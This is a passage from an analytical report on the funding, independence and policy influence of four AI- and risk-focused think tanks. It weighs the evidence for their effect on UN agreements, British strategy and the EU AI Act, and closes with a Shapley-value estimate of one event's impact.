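All four organizations have received money through SFF, and at least three have had large grants from Open Philanthropy. This concentration could narrow the range of views that governments hear. A think tank that wants its grant renewed has a reason to choose subjects its donors care about and to avoid concluding that those subjects matter less than the donors believe. SI's early agreement to limit its other fundraising shows that funders' influence can go further than choosing whom to support.

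It also invites the charge of capture, meaning that private interests have gained control over public decisions. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it, so a critic could suspect that AI policy groups they fund will favour rules that suit leading companies. These investments don't prove that any of the four groups has done so, and GovAI has publicly criticized AI companies' safety frameworks. But suspicion alone could hurt SI, which needs the trust of diplomats from countries that already think a few rich states and companies control AI.

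Some grant evaluators also have ties to grantees. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who sits on GovAI's board, was one of six evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Track in 2025. The track recommended nothing for GovAI but recommended $527,000 for CLTR, whose founder Angus Mercer had co-written the submission on Britain's resilience strategy with Ó hÉigeartaigh. SFF publishes totals for each track but not each evaluator's ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how he affected the recommendations.

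Outsiders can see this overlap because SFF and GovAI publish the names. That is the main argument for disclosure, although disclosure does not make the donors more varied. SFF named nine of its 12 evaluators in 2025, up from six of 12 in 2024. It also marks grants that an evaluator wants to oppose publicly, and none of the grants to these four organizations is marked.

SFF's method allows for some disagreement among evaluators, although they all advise the same donor, Tallinn. They estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to trust each of them. Software then turns these judgments into proposed grants, which he can adjust. SFF designed the process to favour applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are not. In 2025, SI's entire recommendation came from the Main Track, while TFS's came from a separate Freedom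 Track. Under a simple majority vote, one or both might have received nothing.

Matching is a more direct remedy. SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025 partly to make its recipients more independent, and it gave applicants who accepted them a better chance of a large recommendation. Open Philanthropy's offer to CLTR is similar. With the full match, CLTR would have £10 million, 30 percent of it from other donors. But a match broadens an organization's support only if the other donors are new. If Coefficient Giving's money unlocked Tallinn's pledge to GovAI, GovAI would depend on the same two sources as before.

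The other donors are also more closely connected than they appear. Tallinn is linked to the Future of Life Institute, for example, and SFF recommended $522,000 for Longview in 2024. The Swiss government was clearly outside this group, but its CHF 50,000 was less than 4 percent of what Open Philanthropy later gave SI. Much larger sums from one government could cause a different problem, because SI has to work with all the other governments.

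The four behave quite differently, which is a better reply to the worry about narrow views. Both funders mostly give general support, which recipients can spend as they choose. SFF has funded both TFS and CeSIA, which run the red lines campaign, and the three organizations that did not sign it. The shared donors do not seem to have imposed a single strategy. They may have influenced the choice of subject more, since three of the four now work only on AI.

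SI may be in more danger from losing a donor than from doing what a donor wants. It received an average of $1.1 million a year from its two main funders, and about two thirds of that came from Open Philanthropy. Among its other known donors, only the FTX Future Fund, which no longer exists, gave anything close to Open Philanthropy's share.

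## What influence did each seek, and what can be shown?

A think tank can influence policy in at least four ways. It can put a neglected subject on officials' agenda, change the wording of a law or agreement, help build an institution, or train people who later take jobs where decisions are made. SI started with the agenda and moved on to texts and institutions when the UN began negotiating about AI. CLTR has mostly tried to change British strategies and how the government assesses risk. GovAI is most visible for the people it trains, although it also wants its research to influence rules. TFS has worked on the text of European law and tried to influence the agenda through its red lines campaign.

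Most claims of success come from the organizations themselves. A funder's assessment is somewhat better evidence, though funders want their grants to have worked. An official acknowledgement shows that a government or UN body knew the group and valued it, but it seldom shows that officials did anything differently as a result. Independent accounts by people who watched the decision being made would be the best evidence, but these are rare.

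### Existential risk on the UN's agenda

The biggest longtermist success at the UN was the appearance of existential risk in *Our Common Agenda*, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI) does not take credit for it. In its 2022 review, SI wrote that Toby Ord and staff from CSER and the Future of Life Institute had helped to introduce the idea through personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. This account comes from the longtermist side, but SI had no reason to credit others. SI also said that the same office later asked it to help develop the agenda.

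SI's own contribution is easier to document because the UN's disaster risk office, UNDRR, published it. SI wrote a study for the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk. Digital Watch describes the study as the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* presents biotechnology and AI as the study's main concerns, and places both existential risk and technological hazards within the Framework's scope. This helps officials, who can then work on such risks without asking governments for a new mandate.

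SI's founders also wrote a briefing note with colleagues from UNDRR, the International Science Council, CSER and University College London. According to UNDRR, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) identified ten geological, biological, technological or social hazards that could grow into global or existential catastrophes. These hazards can affect several systems at once and get past the usual defences, and climate change and AI could make them worse.

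The note also counts against one of Sempere's criticisms. He had called the interest that UNDRR and the International Science Council expressed after SI's workshop with CSER "extremely non-committal", and asked what it would lead to. About a year later, staff from both organizations co-authored the note. Their involvement is the best evidence that SI's early meetings led to something, although CSER had proposed the workshop, and a briefing note does not commit any government to act.

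### Wording in the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact gave the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI) a chance to influence an agreement among states. Before writing its 2023 submission, SI held three workshops and read other organizations' submissions so that it could add to their proposals instead of repeating them. SI's paper *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* recommended more AI training for UN staff and experts from poorer countries, a forum to coordinate AI auditors (modelled on one for nuclear regulators), international sharing of information about AI incidents, and "interoperable" safety standards, which can differ between countries as long as they work together.

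SI's proposal on standards can be followed through the negotiations. SI wanted standards that would "respect member states' diverging values and regulatory frameworks while remaining interoperable". Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces the first full draft of the Compact, the 2024 zero draft, which called on standard-setting organizations to promote "the harmonization of AI standards". Harmonization suggests that everyone moves toward the same standard. In the final version, which appears in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, governments asked instead for "interoperable artificial intelligence standards".

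The wording therefore moved closer to SI's proposal, but SI may not have caused the change. The zero draft already used "interoperability" elsewhere in its section on AI, and any government that wanted to keep its own rules had a reason to prefer the word. The change also did not last. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, lists "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches as a subject for discussion and does not mention standards.

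SI's less common proposals are a better test of its influence, because fewer others could have been responsible for their adoption. Neither the Compact's AI commitments nor the 2025 resolution includes the auditing forum or the sharing of incidents. Training for poorer countries is prominent in both, but it was already in the zero draft and many governments wanted it.

SI also responded to the zero draft in 2024. *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (SebastianSchmidt, 2024) summarizes the seven-page response for readers in the EA movement. SI praised the draft for proposing specific new bodies, but thought it should distinguish narrow AI from advanced AI, set red lines, and recognize what the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain. It also noted that the draft did not say where or how countries would make decisions about AI.

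The Compact's AI commitments set no red lines and do not treat advanced AI separately. The 2025 resolution partly addressed SI's question about decisions. It requires the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a review of the Compact in the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027. Governments will therefore have a forum for preparing a decision, but no body will yet be responsible for making it.

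### Who designed the UN Scientific Panel?

SI's 2023 submission did not propose a scientific panel, and the zero draft included one before SI responded to the draft. Minkara writes on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington that the panel is the "direct product" of a recommendation by a high-level advisory body that reported to the Secretary-General. SI can therefore claim at most to have helped design the panel through its advice in 2025.

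Many other organizations also gave advice. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, organizations had three weeks in February 2025 to send written proposals. Member states then went through a zero draft five times and received four revisions, the last in July. The International Chamber of Commerce proposed line-by-line edits on behalf of business (ICC, 2025). Rights groups sent Article 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) to the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors leading the talks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested one advisory council for industry, another for civil society, and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The final resolution includes neither council but lets the panel consult outside experts informally.

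Some of the changes must have disappointed anyone worried about fast-moving frontier AI. The Compact's zero draft had provided for reports every six months and early warnings when necessary. The panel's own zero draft, which the ICC quoted in its response, included assessments of AI's "capabilities" and "timely and adaptive outputs". Negotiators removed both phrases. The panel must now give governments one summary report a year, and can add briefs on particular themes if it thinks they are needed.

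*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, shows how closely the groups giving this advice were connected. It drew on a workshop that Carnegie held with the Oxford initiative in July 2024. Its 24 authors include Seifert and Stauffer of SI, Ó hÉigeartaigh of GovAI's board, and Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford initiative and leads GovAI's work on international governance.

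The paper argued that no single organization could produce scientific assessments that were fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so it recommended two. At the UN, governments would help write broad reports, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 195 states approve each summary line by line and a full cycle takes five to seven years. A separate international body, led by independent scientists, would assess the risks of advanced AI every year.

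The UN chose a different model. Its experts serve in a personal capacity and report annually, and the resolution does not require governments to approve their reports. This is closer to the scientist-led UN process that Pouget and colleagues had warned against because it might dilute the material on risk without gaining much political support. They also noted that being an author did not mean agreeing with every point, so the outcome was not necessarily a defeat for SI or GovAI. But it does show that governments can choose a different model even when a well-connected group publishes a detailed plan a year before the decision.

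Trager also co-wrote a later Oxford design for the panel, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall 2025), which drew lessons from other fields, including nuclear proliferation and civil aviation. A diplomat who received similar advice from SI, GovAI and Oxford might have thought that three independent sources agreed, when some of the same people had been working on the question together.

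None of these groups would gain much from proving that it had shaped the panel. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel's value comes from its independence, and that its first report did not make clear how the panel secures it. Evidence that a privately funded think tank had designed the panel would make that criticism harder to answer.

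### British strategy and European law

CLTR's influence is easiest to look for in two British documents from 2023. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published that June, aims to make the country resilient to a spectrum of biological threats by 2030. It created a system to monitor threats and made a lead minister responsible for reporting to Parliament every year. Four people commented on the strategy in the UK Government's launch press release, *Dowden*, and only Cassidy Nelson, CLTR's head of biosecurity policy, did not work for the government.

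That is an official acknowledgement of CLTR's standing, but the press release does not credit CLTR with any part of the strategy. In *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues particularly welcomed the clearer leadership and accountability, so CLTR got some of what it wanted. Others may have wanted the same things, since the government's call for evidence drew 118 responses, almost half of them from academics, according to Freshfields' *UK biological security strategy*. The government was also already planning to update its much-criticized 2018 strategy, and an update was to be expected after COVID-19.

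The other document is the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified list of emergencies that could affect the whole country. The government also publishes a shorter version. The assessment used to estimate how likely each emergency was over the next two years. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the period is now five years for accidents and natural hazards, but still two for deliberate attacks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the longer period.

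The change makes rare disasters look less negligible. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, its chance is about 2 percent over two years and 4.9 percent over five. But the change raises the figures for all rare accidents and natural hazards by about the same factor, so it hardly affects their order. It also does not affect the figures for engineered pandemics started on purpose, which are among CLTR's main concerns.

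The Royal Academy of Engineering is a strong rival to CLTR for the credit. Its *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* explains that the Cabinet Office commissioned the work in 2021 to examine the method used in the 2019 assessment. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) reports that the findings fed into the 2023 version. The university has an interest in publicizing this because one of its professors led the review, but the government's commission is a matter of record. CLTR may well have argued for the same change in private.

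Founders Pledge recommended CLTR to donors that August, soon after both documents came out. The recommendation is a useful outside judgement of the organization, but it cannot show who caused either change.

The Future Society's influence in Brussels is similarly hard to show. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, TFS argued for several tiers of rules for general-purpose AI, with the strictest for the most capable models. The final Act has two tiers. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, with some exceptions for open-source models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious dangers. This resembles what TFS had asked for, but the Spanish government, which was chairing the negotiations among member states, also supported a tiered approach, so the resemblance does not show that TFS changed the outcome.

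The code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties is even harder to trace to one group. The process had nearly a thousand participants, and independent experts wrote the drafts. GovAI has the clearer connection because Anderljung, as a vice-chair, directly influenced the text. He shared that influence with the other chairs, however, and had to take account of the participants' comments.

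### Where GovAI's people went

GovAI's annual report gives three examples of where alumni of its programmes went in 2025: Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. These are good places from which to influence AI policy, but GovAI chose the examples, so they do not show what a typical fellow does next.

Even a complete list would not show whether GovAI made the difference, because people who can win such competitive places might have found influential jobs without it. A fairer test would compare the fellows with applicants who just missed a place, and count how many in each group were working on AI policy a few years later. GovAI turns away enough applicants to make this comparison possible.

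GovAI's researchers also advise official bodies directly. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, thanks Trager and his team for "invaluable" help with its AI Governance Dialogue, an event separate from the UN's Global Dialogue. The ITU lists his two Oxford posts as well as his GovAI one, so GovAI can claim only part of the credit.

CLTR and GovAI overlap in Britain too. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Angus Mercer* page lists a report that CLTR's two founders wrote with nine others, including Ord, Nelson and Anderljung. If a minister adopted one of the report's recommendations, several organizations could truthfully say they helped write it.

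### How much was a dinner worth?

SI's 2021 dinner for biosecurity researchers and diplomats is a small example of the problem of assigning credit. One grantmaker valued the dinner at about $50,000, at least seven times the $6,000 to $7,000 that SI spent. SI warned that its estimates of its own impact were "at best, educated guesses".

The grantmaker's figure covers the value of the whole dinner. SI's counterfactual impact also depends on what the visiting researchers would have done without SI. SI thought they would have been unlikely to meet such senior people in a setting where they could talk freely. If they had a 50 percent chance of arranging something equally good themselves, SI added $25,000 of value. If the chance was 87 percent, SI added only about as much as it spent.

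Another difficulty is that several participants may have been essential. Suppose the dinner needed both SI and the researchers. Each could then claim the full $50,000 as counterfactual impact, and together they would claim $100,000 for a dinner worth half that. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting by averaging what each participant adds on joining, across every possible order of joining. SI and the researchers would get $25,000 each. If the senior diplomats were also essential, each of the three would get about $16,700, which is still more than twice what SI spent.

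In his comments on the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's (SI) review, Sempere wrote that he was very unsure of SI's counterfactual impact and its Shapley value because it had mostly worked on joint projects. He asked whether the workshops with CSER would have happened anyway, and how much less likely the biosecurity researchers would have been to make their contacts without SI. He suggested that SI estimate how much its work would improve *Our Common Agenda* and how much money the agenda would influence. He sketched a model in which the benefits came through foreign aid, but he expected it to be wrong and wanted to see SI's own.

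SI thanked him for "very reasonable critiques" and said it was using them to improve how it communicated with the EA community. It did not provide the estimates. It pointed him to its blog but said the blog was written for a UN audience and that he might understandably remain undecided.

Sempere later said, with the difficulty of running an organization in mind, that he had set the bar too high and would now give such feedback privately. He did not withdraw his question about SI's share. The question was fair even for an organization with one full-time worker, because SI could easily have answered part of it by asking the researchers, before they travelled to Geneva, whom they already expected to meet.
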